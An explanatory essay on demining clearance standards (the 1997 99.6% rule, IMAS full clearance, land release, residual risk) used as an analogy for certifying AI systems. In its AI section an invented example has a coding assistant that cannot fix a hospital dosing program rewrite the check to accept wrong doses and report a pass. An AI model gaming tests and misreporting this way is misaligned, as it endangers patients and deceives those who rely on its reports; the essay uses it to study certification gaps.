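# The 99.6% mine clearance standard, full clearance, and acceptable residual failure in certified AI systems

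## What are the two standards, and what has to be certified in an AI system?

Humanitarian demining means finding and removing landmines and other explosives from land that civilians will use after a war. Two international standards have defined when that work is finished. The first, published by the United Nations in 1997, required removing 99.6% of the mines in an area, so a field that began with 250 mines could pass with one still in it. The second, introduced in the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS) of 2001, requires full clearance instead of a percentage. Full clearance means removing or destroying all explosive hazards from a specified area to a specified depth.

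People who certify AI systems face a similar problem. Certification is a formal statement by a developer, an auditor or an authority that a system meets a stated requirement, and it relies on a search that may have missed something. Whoever writes the requirement must decide how much undetected harmful behaviour a certified system may contain, and who is liable for it. A rule for AI could allow a stated remainder, as the 99.6% standard does, or allow none within stated limits, as full clearance does. How much we can learn from demining about that choice depends on what deminers do in practice.

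### What is in the ground

The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS), which maintains the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS), defines a mine in its *Glossary of mine action terms, definitions and abbreviations* (2003) as a munition that explodes through the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. Anti-personnel blast mines are small, flat cylinders, typically 6 to 14 centimetres across. A few kilograms of pressure on the top is often enough to fire one (Keeley, *Understanding Landmines and Mine Action*, 2003). Fragmentation mines throw out pieces of metal, usually after someone walks into a tripwire. Anti-tank mines are much larger, and most need more than a person's weight to set them off. Soldiers tend to bury mines only a few centimetres down because that is quicker. Many mines have plastic cases, and in some the firing pin is the only metal part, which makes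 them hard to find with a metal detector.

Old battlefields also hold munitions other than mines. Unexploded ordnance is shells, grenades, bombs and other munitions that were fired or dropped but failed to explode. The failure rate can be as low as 1 or 2% or as high as 30 to 40%, according to *A Guide to Mine Action* (2014), a handbook from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), which helps to produce the standards. Abandoned ordnance is ammunition that a fighting force left behind unused. Smith, who has managed demining groups and kept a database of demining accidents for fifteen years, writes in *Why is Humanitarian Mine Action a world apart from military demining?* (2016) that, in his experience, these other munitions injure more civilians than mines do in most areas. He adds that most civilian accidents happen when people deliberately handle a munition, out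 of curiosity or to sell the metal. The term "explosive hazards" covers all of these objects, and deminers remove all of them.

### Why an army can leave mines behind

Armies also demine, but for a different purpose, which UNMAS's *5 Pillars of Mine Action* gives as "to breach minefields, not to clear them". An attacking force needs a path through a minefield while under fire from the defenders. More soldiers die the longer they spend in the minefield, so a fast breach that misses some mines can leave fewer dead than a slow one that misses none. NATO's planning rate for breaching by hand is one square metre a minute, which Keeley puts at about thirty times the usual humanitarian pace. Armies also use explosive hoses, rollers, ploughs, and flails, which beat the ground with weighted chains. Smith describes two such machines, a Soviet tank with rollers and an American mine plough, that were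 wrecked by anti-tank mines and left all the anti-personnel mines in place. A commander under fire may still find such a machine useful.

Humanitarian deminers do not work under fire, and they clear land for farmers, herders and children. These people did not agree to a military risk and get no military benefit from it. Smith holds that the risk to them should be as close to zero as possible, and that deminers must therefore leave no explosive hazard behind.

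Clearing land this thoroughly by hand is slow. Every organisation that contributed figures to GICHD's *A Study of Manual Mine Clearance* (2005) quoted an average of about 50 square metres per deminer per day, but the study calculated 15 to 20 by dividing the area cleared at individual sites by the days worked. At that rate, one deminer would need more than a year of working days to search a football pitch.

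### How a deminer works a lane

Most of this searching is still manual. The team marks a start line on ground known to be safe, and each deminer advances from there along a lane one metre wide. Only one person works in a lane, and according to Keeley, working lanes are about 20 metres apart so that an explosion is less likely to hurt deminers in neighbouring lanes. The deminer must not step beyond a stick laid across the front of the lane.

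The deminer first feels for tripwires in front of the stick by pushing a thin rod forward near the ground and slowly lifting it, then cuts the vegetation and searches with a metal detector. The detector's search zone is shaped like a cone or a dome and reaches its full depth only under the centre of the search head, so the deminer moves the head forward by half its width at a time and overlaps the sweeps. Smith advises teams to practise beforehand on a disarmed mine buried at the required depth, to be sure that the detector can find the mines they expect in that soil.

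If the detector gives no signal, the deminer moves the stick forward and begins again. The length of each advance varies between organisations. Keeley describes about 20 centimetres, and Smith describes about half a metre.

The deminer treats every signal as a mine until it turns out to be something else. After marking the spot and putting the detector aside, the deminer digs towards the object from the side, because pressure on the top could set it off. Accidental detonation at this stage is the most common demining accident. The object is nearly always scrap. Estimates that Keeley collected range from ten metal fragments per mine in Cambodia to a thousand in the former Yugoslavia. The deminer removes the scrap too, because many projects use metal-free ground to prove to inspectors that the deminer has searched all of it. If the object is a mine, the deminer marks it and leaves the lane,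 and the team leader usually blows up the day's finds in the evening.

Practitioners disagree about the prodder, a thin metal spike used to feel for hard objects in the soil. Keeley describes deminers pushing it in every 3 centimetres, at an angle of 30 degrees, to locate the source of a signal. Smith accepts it for uncovering an object but not for finding one. In trials Smith designed in 2004, prodding missed every mine deeper than 10 centimetres, and the deminers pressed so hard on the shallow ones that real mines would have exploded. Where the soil contains too much metal for a detector to work, Smith proposes digging away the whole surface to an agreed depth instead.

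Marking matters as much as detection, because a deminer can also miss a mine by never searching the spot where it lies. At first, deminers searched exactly the metre they recorded. Some mines lay on the line between two lanes, where neither search caught them, and deminers lost their feet. Deminers now search the full length of a 120-centimetre stick but record only the middle metre, so searches in adjacent lanes overlap by 20 centimetres. They also mark where each mine lay. Soldiers usually lay defensive minefields in a pattern, so if the markers show a gap in it with no trace of an explosion, the team may search deeper there or extend the area.

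### Who answers for which part of the work

The organisation that does all this is called the operator, and it may be a charity, a company or a state unit. A national authority oversees it. UNMAS's *Land Release* (2009) describes this authority as a government body, often a committee of several ministries, that regulates and coordinates mine action in its country. Where no such authority exists, the UN or another international body may stand in. The authority sets the clearance requirements, including what counts as "all reasonable effort", the IMAS test of whether enough was done before land is released. It usually also accredits operators, formally recognising them as competent.

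Donors pay for most of the work. Smith named the United States, Japan and the European Union as the largest donors in 2016. Land users often know better than anyone where the explosives are, and they are at risk from any that the search missed.

Land goes through two kinds of check before handover: quality assurance, which means checking the process while the deminers work, and quality control, which means inspecting the finished ground. Operators do some of this themselves, and the authority or a donor may send outside inspectors. In Smith's experience, the UN's outside checks "rarely" happen effectively. At handover, the authority typically accepts the land on behalf of the local community, and a handover certificate records the acceptance. The certificate applies to a piece of ground, unlike accreditation, which applies to an organisation.

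### What a certificate for an AI system covers

An AI certificate can likewise cover either a developer's procedures, much as accreditation covers a demining operator, or a single system. Certifying a system is closer to certifying a cleared field. The test then covers a particular version of a trained model and whatever the model can act on, such as a company's files or a car's steering.

The developer builds the system, is normally the first to test it, and fixes the problems found. An outside auditor or a government body may test it again. A different business, the deployer, often puts the system into use. The people it can harm include customers, patients and passers-by who never chose to use it. No role closely matches that of the donor in mine clearance, because developers and their customers generally bear the cost.

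Testers give the system tasks, record what it writes and does, and compare the record with the requirement. Some tasks imitate ordinary use. In others, called red-teaming, testers try to provoke the system into doing harm.

A harmful behaviour is a way of acting that would cause harm and that the system can show in use. In an invented example, a hospital asks an AI coding assistant to repair a program that calculates drug doses. The program comes with an automatic check that compares its results with doses known to be correct. The assistant fails to find the fault, rewrites the check so that it accepts the wrong dose, and reports that the program now passes. The assistant is liable to do the same on other jobs where it cannot find the fault, so this is a behaviour rather than a single slip. If the testers had set only repairs that the assistant could manage, the behaviour would not have appeared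 in testing, and the assistant would have gone into service with an undetected harmful behaviour.

### Three quantities that share a name

The "failure rate" of a cleared field or a tested AI system can mean at least three things, and a limit on one does not set a limit on the others.

The 99.6% standard refers to the removal rate, which is the share of the original hazards that the search found and removed. If a field measuring 100 metres by 100 metres contains 250 mines and deminers remove 249, the removal rate is 99.6%. The rate is the same if the coding assistant started with 250 distinct harmful behaviours and its developer found and corrected 249.

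Residual density is the number of hazards left per unit of land, regardless of how many there were before clearance. The field covers 10,000 square metres and one mine remains, so the residual density is 0.0001 mines per square metre. *Quality Standards for Demining* (Trevelyan, 2000) uses this measure for minefields in Afghanistan. An AI system has no land area, so somebody has to choose another unit. If the certificate covers 500 kinds of programming job and one harmful behaviour remains, the residual density is one harmful behaviour per 500 kinds of job.

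The failure rate per use is the probability that one visit to the land, or one use of the system, causes the harm in question. A rough figure for the field takes a little arithmetic. Someone who walks straight across takes about 140 steps. A foot touches a small blast mine if the centre of the mine lies within a patch of roughly 0.07 square metres around the foot. The whole walk therefore covers about 10 of the 10,000 square metres:

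140 × 0.07 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.001

If the mine could be anywhere in the field and any touch sets it off, the walker runs a risk of about one in a thousand.

So a single missed mine leaves 0.4% of the original mines in the ground, a density of 0.0001 mines per square metre, and a 0.1% risk per crossing. If the field had held 500 mines and the team had removed 498, the removal rate would have been the same, but the remaining mines would have had twice the density and posed roughly twice the risk per crossing.

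The risk from the same mines can also vary with land use and season. Trevelyan points out that a single device is more dangerous on a footpath or in a marketplace than on open grazing land. In Cambodia, families routinely use some mined areas in the dry season, when the soil is hard and grass roots reinforce it. They keep their children and animals off these areas in the wet season, when mines go off more easily and casualties rise sharply.

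The coding assistant's failure rate per use depends on how often dangerous jobs come up and how often the assistant then misbehaves. Suppose one job in a hundred is a repair it cannot manage, and it tampers with the check in one of every twenty such jobs. The failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000 jobs. A deployer that runs 10,000 jobs a day should expect about five falsified checks a day.

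## Where did the 99.6% standard come from, and why was it dropped?

Demining for civilians began in the late 1980s, and for several years there was no agreed definition of a cleared field. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *Humanitarian Mine Action* (2000) reports that when people began to recognise the mine problem, between 1989 and 1993, they had no casualty statistics, and no agency had experience of clearing mines in peacetime. The UN, charities and companies each worked out their own methods.

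Smith gives the most detailed account of those years in *Why we need standards*. He began demining in 1994 and found that no two organisations worked the same way or agreed on how thoroughly the ground had to be searched. Training lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and most trainers did not know how the mines worked. Several times he came across different groups searching the same area for different donors. One company was collecting money for clearing ground that held no mines, and its deminers set off charges to make it look as if they were destroying mines.

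Smith is not a neutral witness. He sat for eleven years on the board that revises the IMAS and was its last elected member, and he accuses UNMAS and GICHD of pushing the elected members out to gain control of the standards. But other sources support his account of the disorder of the 1990s. Lauritzen and Larsen (1997), in *Quality Assurance for Civilian Mine and Munitions Clearance*, reported that most operators followed military procedures, and that their quality control often meant clearing part of the area a second time by the same method. *Humanitarian Mine Action* (1999), written by campaigners for Landmine Monitor, described the clearance of Kuwait after the Gulf War, the largest commercial operation until then. The operation cost $700 million, and 84 of the 4,000 foreign deminers died. Inspectors still found mines afterwards, and large areas had to be surveyed again.

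### The conference in Denmark and the clause of 1997

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked for an international meeting on mine clearance, which took place in Geneva in July 1995. The Danish government then held a conference on demining technology from 2 to 4 July 1996, with support from the UN's Department of Humanitarian Affairs, according to the UN record of the event. Working groups there recommended standards for all aspects of mine clearance and agreed on a definition of "clearance". A UN-led group developed their proposals into the International Standards for Humanitarian Mine Clearance Operations, released in March 1997. *Assistance in mine action* (1999), a report by the UN Secretary-General, gives this official history. Deminers often call the 1997 standards the Copenhagen standards.

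Smith thinks the document was an embarrassment, and blames the UN's choice of delegates. He says the UN invited managers rather than working deminers, and that most of them were former soldiers who fell back on their military training. The standards called for visors 13 millimetres thick, combat helmets and something close to a bomb suit. They also required deminers to work so far apart that a whole team often could not have worked on one site. Smith did not attend the conference, so his account of the delegates is second-hand.

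*Issues for discussion*, a paper for a 1999 meeting of experts held under the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, reproduces the clearance clause from paragraphs 5.9 and 5.10 of the 1997 standards. An area counted as cleared when "all mines and munitions have been removed and/or destroyed". The standard and depth of clearance had to suit the planned use of the land and be achievable with the time and resources available. The contractor had to achieve "at least 99.6% of the agreed standard of clearance". The target for every UN-sponsored programme was to remove all mines and unexploded ordnance to a depth of 200 millimetres.

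The clause refers to 99.6% of an agreed standard, not 99.6% of the mines, and it is hard to see what that would mean if the agreed standard is that all mines are gone. Readers interpreted the figure in the obvious way, as a share of the mines (Landmine Monitor) or of the munitions (Lauritzen and Larsen).

The 1997 text already required the removal of everything down to a stated depth, which is close to what the IMAS later required. The percentage was an allowance added to that requirement. In this respect, the 2001 change was smaller than a move from 99.6% to 100% suggests.

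### Why 99.6?

Nobody seems to have published a derivation of the figure. Neither the UN's accounts of the standards nor the figure's critics give a calculation for it, although the decimal place suggests there was one. Trevelyan, who wanted a figure with reasons behind it and reviewed the literature in 2000, did not report finding any reasons for this one.

The 99.6% figure may be older than the 1997 standards. In an article presented in May 1997, Lauritzen and Larsen wrote that the UN had defined 99.6% as the satisfactory level and that the standards published that March "also" stated it. The word "also" suggests an earlier use, but they did not name one. Smith believes that the Copenhagen conference agreed on the figure, but the Secretary-General's summary of the conference mentions only a definition of clearance, with no percentage.

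According to Landmine Monitor, which took the point from a 1998 book chapter by Don Hubert, the UN wanted a number to make commercial contracting easier. The wording of the clause fits this, since it requires "the contractor" to achieve 99.6%. A company bidding for a job needs to know what it has to deliver, and no honest company could guarantee that it would miss nothing. This would explain a numerical standard, but not the choice of 99.6%, since 99% or 99.9% would have served equally well.

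### What the critics objected to

Critics began objecting within months of publication. Some thought the figure was too low, some thought it was too high in places, and others thought it had no practical meaning at any level.

Lauritzen and Larsen argued that a deminer has no way to prove 99.6% clearance, because almost nobody knows how many munitions a site held to begin with. They also argued that a single figure cannot suit all land. Leaving four mines in a thousand is not good enough for a school or a kindergarten, they said, while the owner of a meadow might be satisfied with less than 99.6%.

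Lauritzen and Larsen proposed checking the operator's procedures instead of the finished ground, using the ISO 9000 family of quality-management standards that factories follow. In their example from 1996, their firm inspected the clearance of about 100,000 square metres of seabed in Beirut harbour. The first inspections showed that the divers' working methods did not match the written procedures, and it took three revisions to make them match. An inspector who only looked for leftover shells could easily have missed this mismatch. Lauritzen and Larsen were consulting engineers who did such inspections for a living, so they stood to gain from this remedy, but their point about the unknown starting number does not depend on it.

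Smith agrees that nobody could check the figure, and adds that nobody could aim for it. Deminers try to find everything, he writes, if only to protect themselves. Using the allowance for missed mines would mean leaving one where they and their team are about to kneel. The misses are accidents, so permitting a certain number of them would not change how deminers work.

Landmine Monitor considered the 99.6% standard too low. Humanitarian deminers aim to clear every mine in a minefield, and the standard would let them leave four in every thousand. A Norwegian defence research report, *Quality and equipment considerations in humanitarian demining*, reached a similar conclusion because mines could remain the leading cause of death in a region even after clearance to 99.6%.

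These objections partly conflict with Smith's. If deminers never aimed for 99.6%, raising the figure would not have changed what they did. Landmine Monitor worried mainly that commercial contractors might put speed ahead of thoroughness to increase their profit. It cited no case of a contractor using the 0.4% as an excuse, though such a case would have been hard to identify because there was no way to measure the removal rate. It still wanted every organisation to follow the 1997 standards, because it thought weak rules were better than the lack of control it saw in commercial work.

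The best corroboration of Smith comes from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's expert committee on mine clearance, which had no apparent quarrel with the UN. About 161 delegates from governments, international organisations and charities attended its meeting in Geneva in September 1999. The Convention's *Meeting Report* (1999) lists several problems with the standards. There were no common guidelines for measuring or objectively verifying 99.6%. No prodder and few hand-held detectors could safely find mines with very little metal at 200 millimetres, so much of the equipment in use could not meet the depth target. The standards also needed to take account of machines and mine-detection dogs, which operators increasingly used. UNMAS was already reviewing the standards at the time, and one of its staff gave an introductory talk at the session.

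Trevelyan went further in June 2000 and doubted whether anybody was ready to write a replacement. There was "little intellectual foundation on which to build a new standard", he wrote, because nobody had settled what quality was acceptable, how to measure it, or how to train and monitor deminers to achieve it consistently. Most affected countries recorded civilian accidents, the areas cleared and the mines removed, but he knew of no attempt to calculate the actual risk from those records.

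### Who defended a numerical tolerance

Some people at the September 1999 meeting, whom the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention report does not name, defended the 99.6% standard. They argued that contractors still had to aim for 100%, and that the figure only reflected the fact that nobody could ever give an absolute guarantee. They also argued that it did not weaken governments' commitment to clear all mines.

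Any search can miss something. But if contractors have to aim for 100% anyway, the 99.6% figure is useful only for deciding whether a contractor who missed a mine has broken the contract. That requires measuring the removal rate, and people at the same meeting heard that there was no agreed way to do so.

Others defended having some tolerance, but not the 99.6% standard. Lauritzen and Larsen wanted the level to vary from one piece of land to another, depending on the purpose of the clearance and the time, money and equipment available. Trevelyan wanted to limit the density of devices left in the ground, which tracks the risk to land users more closely than the percentage removed does. For Afghanistan, he put the acceptable level somewhere between one device per 10,000 square metres and one per 100,000.

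Some of the people revising the standards also favoured a numerical standard. Their discussions in 2000 included a proposal for an "acceptable quality level" of about 0.3%, a concept borrowed from batch inspection of factory goods. Trevelyan took this to mean that a field could pass with three devices per 1,000 square metres still in it, and pointed out that most Afghan minefields had held fewer than that before clearance began.

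### The revision of 1999 to 2001

Participants at the September 1999 meeting agreed that GICHD would complete the review on behalf of UNMAS, and the United Kingdom agreed in principle to pay for it. The new standards were to be achievable, verifiable and consistent with the treaty.

The treaty does not seem to have forced UNMAS to give up the 99.6% standard. Any percentage seemed to conflict seriously with Article 5, which requires each member state to destroy all anti-personnel mines in mined areas under its control within ten years, although it does not define clearance. Canada therefore compared the treaty with the UN standards and reported that they were not incompatible. In March 2000 the committee decided that the question needed no further action, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Meeting Report* (2000).

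By then GICHD had set up a User Focus Group to advise on conditions in the field and a Technical Committee to review the work. It had also adopted the format used by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). UNMAS told the meeting that a questionnaire had gone to more than 100 interested parties. The original deadline of September 2000 had already slipped, and some of the work was now expected to last until mid-2001.

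The first draft, about twenty standards on a CD-ROM and a website, was ready when the committee met again in December 2000. Delegates from 77 states had registered, and some of them questioned whether 100% clearance was feasible. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Meeting Report* (2000) for that session describes a suggestion to call a country "mine impact free" instead of "mine free". A government could then weigh the cost of removing its last mines against other needs, while keeping its political commitment to remove them all. This different kind of tolerance concerned how much of a country to clear, and would not have allowed deminers to leave mines in a field they had declared finished. The committee recommended more discussion.

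In May 2001, mine-affected countries and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines raised a different worry, that the new standards would complicate procedures and bring unplanned costs. But according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Meeting Report* (2001), the delegates were also pleased that the drafts, "unlike earlier attempts", had gone through workshops in several parts of the world. That lends some support to Smith's complaint that too few people had a say in the 1997 version.

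UNMAS dates the first edition of the IMAS to October 2001. Its definition of clearance kept the requirement to clear all hazards and the reference to depth, but left out the percentage. The reports of the treaty meetings do not record the decision to remove the figure or any formal reasons for it. Judging by the problems listed at the 1999 meeting, the figure was most likely dropped because nobody could verify it. Liability for missed mines does not come up as a reason in the committee's discussions of the standards. The new definition did not solve the verification problem, because an inspector can miss hazards, but it did bring the written requirement into line with what deminers were already trying to achieve.

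Smith considers the 2001 standards, the IMAS, a great improvement, though still "deeply flawed". The committee's reports show that GICHD coordinated the revision for UNMAS from the start, and Smith himself recalls that UNMAS asked GICHD for help and that he was among those called in to advise. This makes his account of who wrote the standards hard to accept as it stands. He maintains that elected representatives of demining organisations and affected countries wrote them, and that the UN did not. Elsewhere he calls GICHD's claim to responsibility for them "entirely untrue". Practitioners clearly influenced the standards, for example on protective equipment, where Smith could draw on his database of accidents, but they did so within a process that UNMAS and GICHD ran.

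### The figure after 2001

The 99.6% standard did not disappear at once when the IMAS came out. Schoeck, writing in December 2001, still called it the prescribed level.

This is less surprising given that the IMAS bind nobody until a national authority adopts them in its own rules or a donor makes them a condition of funding. An authority that had put 99.6% into its national standards in the late 1990s could therefore leave it there, and contracts that referred to those standards would keep the old figure.

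## What does full clearance to a specified depth require?

The definition that replaced the 99.6% standard depends largely on the word "specified". In the 2019 edition of its glossary, UNMAS describes clearance as work to rid a specified area of all explosive ordnance, down to a specified depth or within "other agreed parameters". The definition gives no measurements, so a national authority, or whoever assigns the task, has to set them. Leaving a mine outside those limits does not breach the requirement.

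### All hazards

"Explosive ordnance" includes mines, cluster munitions, booby traps, unexploded ordnance and abandoned ammunition. UNMAS also includes improvised explosive devices (IEDs), or homemade bombs, if they work like a mine or booby trap, fighting in the area has ended and the clearance has a humanitarian purpose.

Full clearance can mean removing only specified types of ordnance. UNMAS defines clearance as the removal of all explosive ordnance, but "cleared land" as land from which deminers have removed all *specified* ordnance. An authority may also release land from the suspicion of mines while shells or grenades could still be there. *AMAS 06.02 Battle Area Clearance* (2024), from Afghanistan's mine action directorate, DMAC, calls for the removal of "all or specified" munitions on battlefields where nobody expects mines. A land user therefore needs to know which hazards the team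 was looking for, as well as where it looked.

### The specified area

Nobody can search a whole country, so the area to be cleared depends on evidence about where the explosives are. UNMAS separates suspected hazardous areas, where the evidence is indirect, from confirmed ones, where it is direct. Indirect evidence includes unfarmed fertile land, a former soldier's account, and an accident whose exact location is unknown. Direct evidence includes craters, munition parts, an explosion set off by an animal, and minefield records that have proved reliable. Fear alone is not evidence, even if it keeps people off the land. The national authority is supposed to adapt these criteria to local conditions.

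*All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021), an advisory technical note that GICHD compiled for UNMAS, describes the boundaries of a hazardous area as in many cases "the best guess". The note illustrates its advice with fictional countries based on field experience. In one of them, someone finds a mine near a community where deminers have worked. The operator's report gives the exact boundaries of its work, and investigators conclude that the mine lay outside the area the operator had been told to clear. Although the mine was just as dangerous to villagers as one inside the boundary, the investigators find no fault with the operator, and the authority reviews its survey rules instead.

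### The specified depth

GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* quotes the IMAS definition of specified depth as the clearance depth that the parties have contracted or agreed, as determined by the national authority or an organisation acting for it. This definition is less prescriptive than the 200-millimetre target in the 1997 standards.

*Clearance Requirements*, which the Cambodian mine action authority (CMAA) signed in October 2014, sets default minimum depths of 13 centimetres for anti-personnel mines and 30 centimetres for anti-tank mines. Operators use these figures when they have no reliable information about how deep the local mines lie. They must go deeper if a survey or the planned use of the land requires it. If they find mines below the contracted depth, they must consult the authority and increase the depth. Both minimums run from the original ground surface to the top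 of the mine. This matters on riverbanks and flood plains, where soil can build up over mines laid near the surface.

Some sites need much more investigation before anyone can choose a depth. At Skallingen, on Denmark's west coast, mines from the Second World War had shifted in the soil, and time and salt water had disabled some of them. The team set the depth by comparing digital models of the terrain over time and studying whether the fuzes and detonators still worked (Jebens, 2013, *Analyzing Functionality of Landmines and Clearance Depth*). Deminers cleared the last functional mines in June 2012, after six years.

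The required depth depends on the planned use of the land, because builders disturb much deeper soil than herders do. According to UNDP's *A Study On Ordnance Depth Distribution In Lao PDR* (2023), teams in many parts of the world clear to a fairly shallow depth and accept that large aircraft bombs may remain far below. The evidence is that these bombs pose little risk while they lie undisturbed. People still find them under German cities almost every week, and disposal teams deal with each one as it is found. In the winter 2026 issue of *Counter-IED Report*, Keeley considers deeply buried items perhaps the main source of risk on cleared land and recommends a special search for bombs before anyone digs foundations.

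Choosing a depth from past finds can also mean accepting a percentage of missed mines. In one of the technical note's examples, deminers investigate every detector signal to 25 centimetres, to be sure of finding all metal down to 20. The authority then learns from its records that 99% of the mines lay at 10 centimetres or less, so it cuts the investigation depth to 15. The note presents this as good practice, because digging out signals in hard ground takes a long time. But if half of the other 1% lay below 15 centimetres, the programme would from then on leave about 0.5% of the mines in the ground, more than the 0.4% that the 1997 standard allowed. Every field would still count as fully cleared. The records contain little information about mines below 25 centimetres, because deminers did not search there, so the true share could be higher.

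Specifying a depth is of little use inside a house, where a bomb might be in a cupboard or behind a door. GICHD explains in its guide that the older definition mentioned only area and depth. UNMAS added the words "other agreed parameters" in 2018. Under the IMAS for buildings, a building is clear when the operator has ensured that no explosives remain on any structural surface, loose item or household fitting. An authority can set similar limits for other places where IEDs are likely, and have inspectors check the work against them.

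### All reasonable effort and the risk that remains

Even within the agreed limits, nobody can promise that every hazard is gone. UNMAS therefore also requires operators to make all reasonable effort, and defines residual risk as the risk that remains after they have done so.

UNMAS explains the requirement in two ways that do not quite match. According to its glossary, the effort is sufficient when further resources would be unreasonable in relation to the results expected. Under the land release standard, the effort is reasonable if one could expect it to have found and removed all explosives present. In soil full of scrap metal, a search that meets the second test might cost more than is reasonable under the first. The national authority has to settle such cases.

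An authority can also require clearance deeper than necessary. In the technical note's example of a badly run programme, machines dig to 30 centimetres, although no mine has been found below 20. The managers refuse to change the rule because they fear blame if a deeper mine causes an accident. Users get their land back slowly, and the country has to ask to extend its treaty deadline. The note counts this as a failure to apply all reasonable effort.

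In UNMAS's view, a government has deemed the remaining risk "tolerably low" if it has approved the land release policy, operators have followed that policy and the authority has accepted the land. UNMAS does not put a number on this risk, so each government decides what is tolerable, and neighbouring countries can reach different judgements.

Keeley would prefer a numerical threshold. He takes a rule of thumb from sectors such as nuclear power, where a risk of one in a million per year is tolerable as long as it is also as low as reasonably practicable. In Laos, which has nearly 8 million people, this would mean about eight casualties a year from explosives, compared with 47 in 2023. Keeley also applies the threshold to just the seven provinces that had casualties, which gives a limit of three. Anyone using a numerical threshold must therefore still decide whose risk to include in the average.

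An operator has to show its effort through records, because finished land looks the same whether or not a mine is still in it. At handover, the technical note asks for a file that sets out:

- what the team did and where, including the area and depth
- who did the work, with what equipment and procedures
- survey reports and proof of internal and external quality checks
- a list and map of all the explosives found, and details of any accidents
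- a formal acknowledgement of the land's final status by the community.

The authority and the operator also need fuller documentation to support this file, including training records, detector tests and the evidence for each major decision. The note gives a fictional case in which such records are useful. Someone finds a mine on cleared land, and investigators discover that the programme's detectors could not reliably find that model, the Type 72, which contains very little metal. Newer detectors can, so the authority has operators search the old sites again. The note counts correcting past work in this way as part of all reasonable effort.

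### One field with two mines

Suppose an authority specifies clearance to 13 centimetres for a field. The team finishes and the authority accepts the land, but two anti-personnel mines remain, one with its top 10 centimetres below the surface and the other with its top 25 centimetres below.

The mine at 10 centimetres is a breach of the clearance requirement because it lies inside the specified area and above the specified depth. If a deminer skipped a strip of ground, the team also fell short of all reasonable effort. But if the team searched every strip by the approved method, with an approved detector that could not pick up this type of mine, it may well have applied all reasonable effort and still handed over a field that was not clear. The danger from the mine would then count as residual risk under the IMAS definition, even though the mine is still a breach. This distinction matters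 when somebody has to pay for an injury.

Leaving the mine at 25 centimetres does not break any requirement, because the team did not have to search that deep. The mine is a residual risk, since someone digging a well or a drainage ditch could still set it off.

The second verdict depends on details. Under the Cambodian rules, missing an anti-tank mine at 25 centimetres would be a breach, since the minimum clearance depth for that type is 30 centimetres. Missing an anti-personnel mine at 25 centimetres would also be a breach if a soldier had buried it at 10 centimetres and floods had since added 15 centimetres of silt, because depth is measured from the original surface. And if the team had already found other mines at 25 centimetres, it should have had the clearance depth increased before continuing.

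### How land release works

Most of the cost of full clearance comes from searching every square metre, so programmes try to clear only land that contains explosives. UNMAS calls the whole process land release. It usually has three steps, although teams may change their order or go straight to clearance.

The first is non-technical survey. A team gathers old records, looks at the site from safe ground and interviews people who know it, including women and children, whom surveyors sometimes overlook. If there is no evidence of explosives, the authority can cancel the land, which means taking it off the list without searching the ground. The technical note suggests, for example, that cancellation might be justified if farmers have worked the land to a depth of 10 centimetres for three years and the landowner and at least two other informants confirm it. UNMAS does not allow an authority to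 cancel a hazardous area merely because it has little effect on the community, though the authority can give such an area lower priority.

The second step is technical survey, in which people, dogs or machines enter the area to look for physical evidence. Where soldiers laid mines in clear rows, deminers can cut lanes across the area until they reach a row and establish its direction. The authority can then release much of the surrounding ground as "reduced" land. Trained searchers can walk into areas contaminated by cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs called submunitions, so survey teams in South-East Asia use a faster method there. The teams divide the land into boxes 50 metres square. In the technical note's example, four searchers with detectors spend about half an hour on each box. They do not try to find everything in it. They record the box as red if it contains a submunition,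 amber if it contains only fragments, and green if they find no evidence.

Clearance comes last, after survey has confirmed which ground is hazardous. Deminers search all of that ground, then continue for a set distance beyond the outermost item they find. Practitioners call this margin the fade-out.

The technical note's fictional teaching examples suggest how much work good surveys can save. In one country, teams resurvey a tenth of the old suspected areas and find no evidence of explosives in 95% of the areas they resurvey. In another, deminers find no mines in over 60% of the areas they clear, so the authority questions the quality of the surveys used to select those areas.

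### Does land release lower the standard?

Smith thinks full clearance requires searching the whole area. He wants no explosive hazard left behind, and it is hard to see how anyone can be sure of that without a search. Keeley makes a narrower complaint. Of the three methods of releasing land, only clearance always involves searching the whole area, and Keeley argues that programmes do not hold survey to the same standard. Land users are told they can use the land in each case. People who stay off a minefield face no risk from it, so a mistaken release can leave them in more danger than before. Keeley concludes that all released land should carry the same residual risk, whatever the method.

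How much a partial search misses depends on how many mines there are and how they lie. One of the technical note's sample criteria would allow a team to reduce land after deminers have searched at least 25% of it by hand and found no direct evidence. Suppose they search exactly a quarter, find every mine in that quarter, and the mines are scattered at random. They would miss a single mine with a probability of 0.75. If there were ten mines, the probability of finding none of them would be

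0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

or about one in eighteen. This kind of search is therefore fairly good at revealing a dense minefield and poor at revealing one or two mines that someone laid to harass the population. Surveyors can improve on these odds when they know how the soldiers laid their mines, because they can choose where to look.

Defenders of land release deny that the standard is lower. UNMAS requires the same level of confidence that land is free of explosives whether the authority has cancelled, reduced or cleared it, and only the evidence differs. GICHD (2011) also complained that too much land was still undergoing full clearance when survey could have released significant parts of it faster and more cheaply. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which has no obvious interest in weaker rules, "strongly supports" land release in *Clear mines* because civilians get their land back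 sooner and deminers can concentrate on places with confirmed mines.

The defenders have the better case where land came under suspicion because of a vague report years ago. Such land may never have held any explosives, in which case a full search would make nobody safer. Smith's objection carries more weight where there is good reason to expect a few scattered mines. Keeley doubts that surveys provide the confidence they should, and UNMAS's rule does not really answer him because it only states how much confidence they should provide. UNMAS also recommends monitoring released land for accidents and missed items, which could help settle the matter. If programmes published finds per square kilometre separately for cancelled, reduced and cleared land, others could check whether survey leaves more behind than clearance does.

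Keeley proposes calculating the fade-out distance instead of relying on a rule of thumb. A programme would measure the distances between the items it has found, calculate their mean and standard deviation, and extend the search by six standard deviations. If the distances are normally distributed, the chance that an item lies beyond the margin is below one in a million. Keeley would use the same margin around areas that dogs have marked, since dogs have proved unreliable as the main search method.

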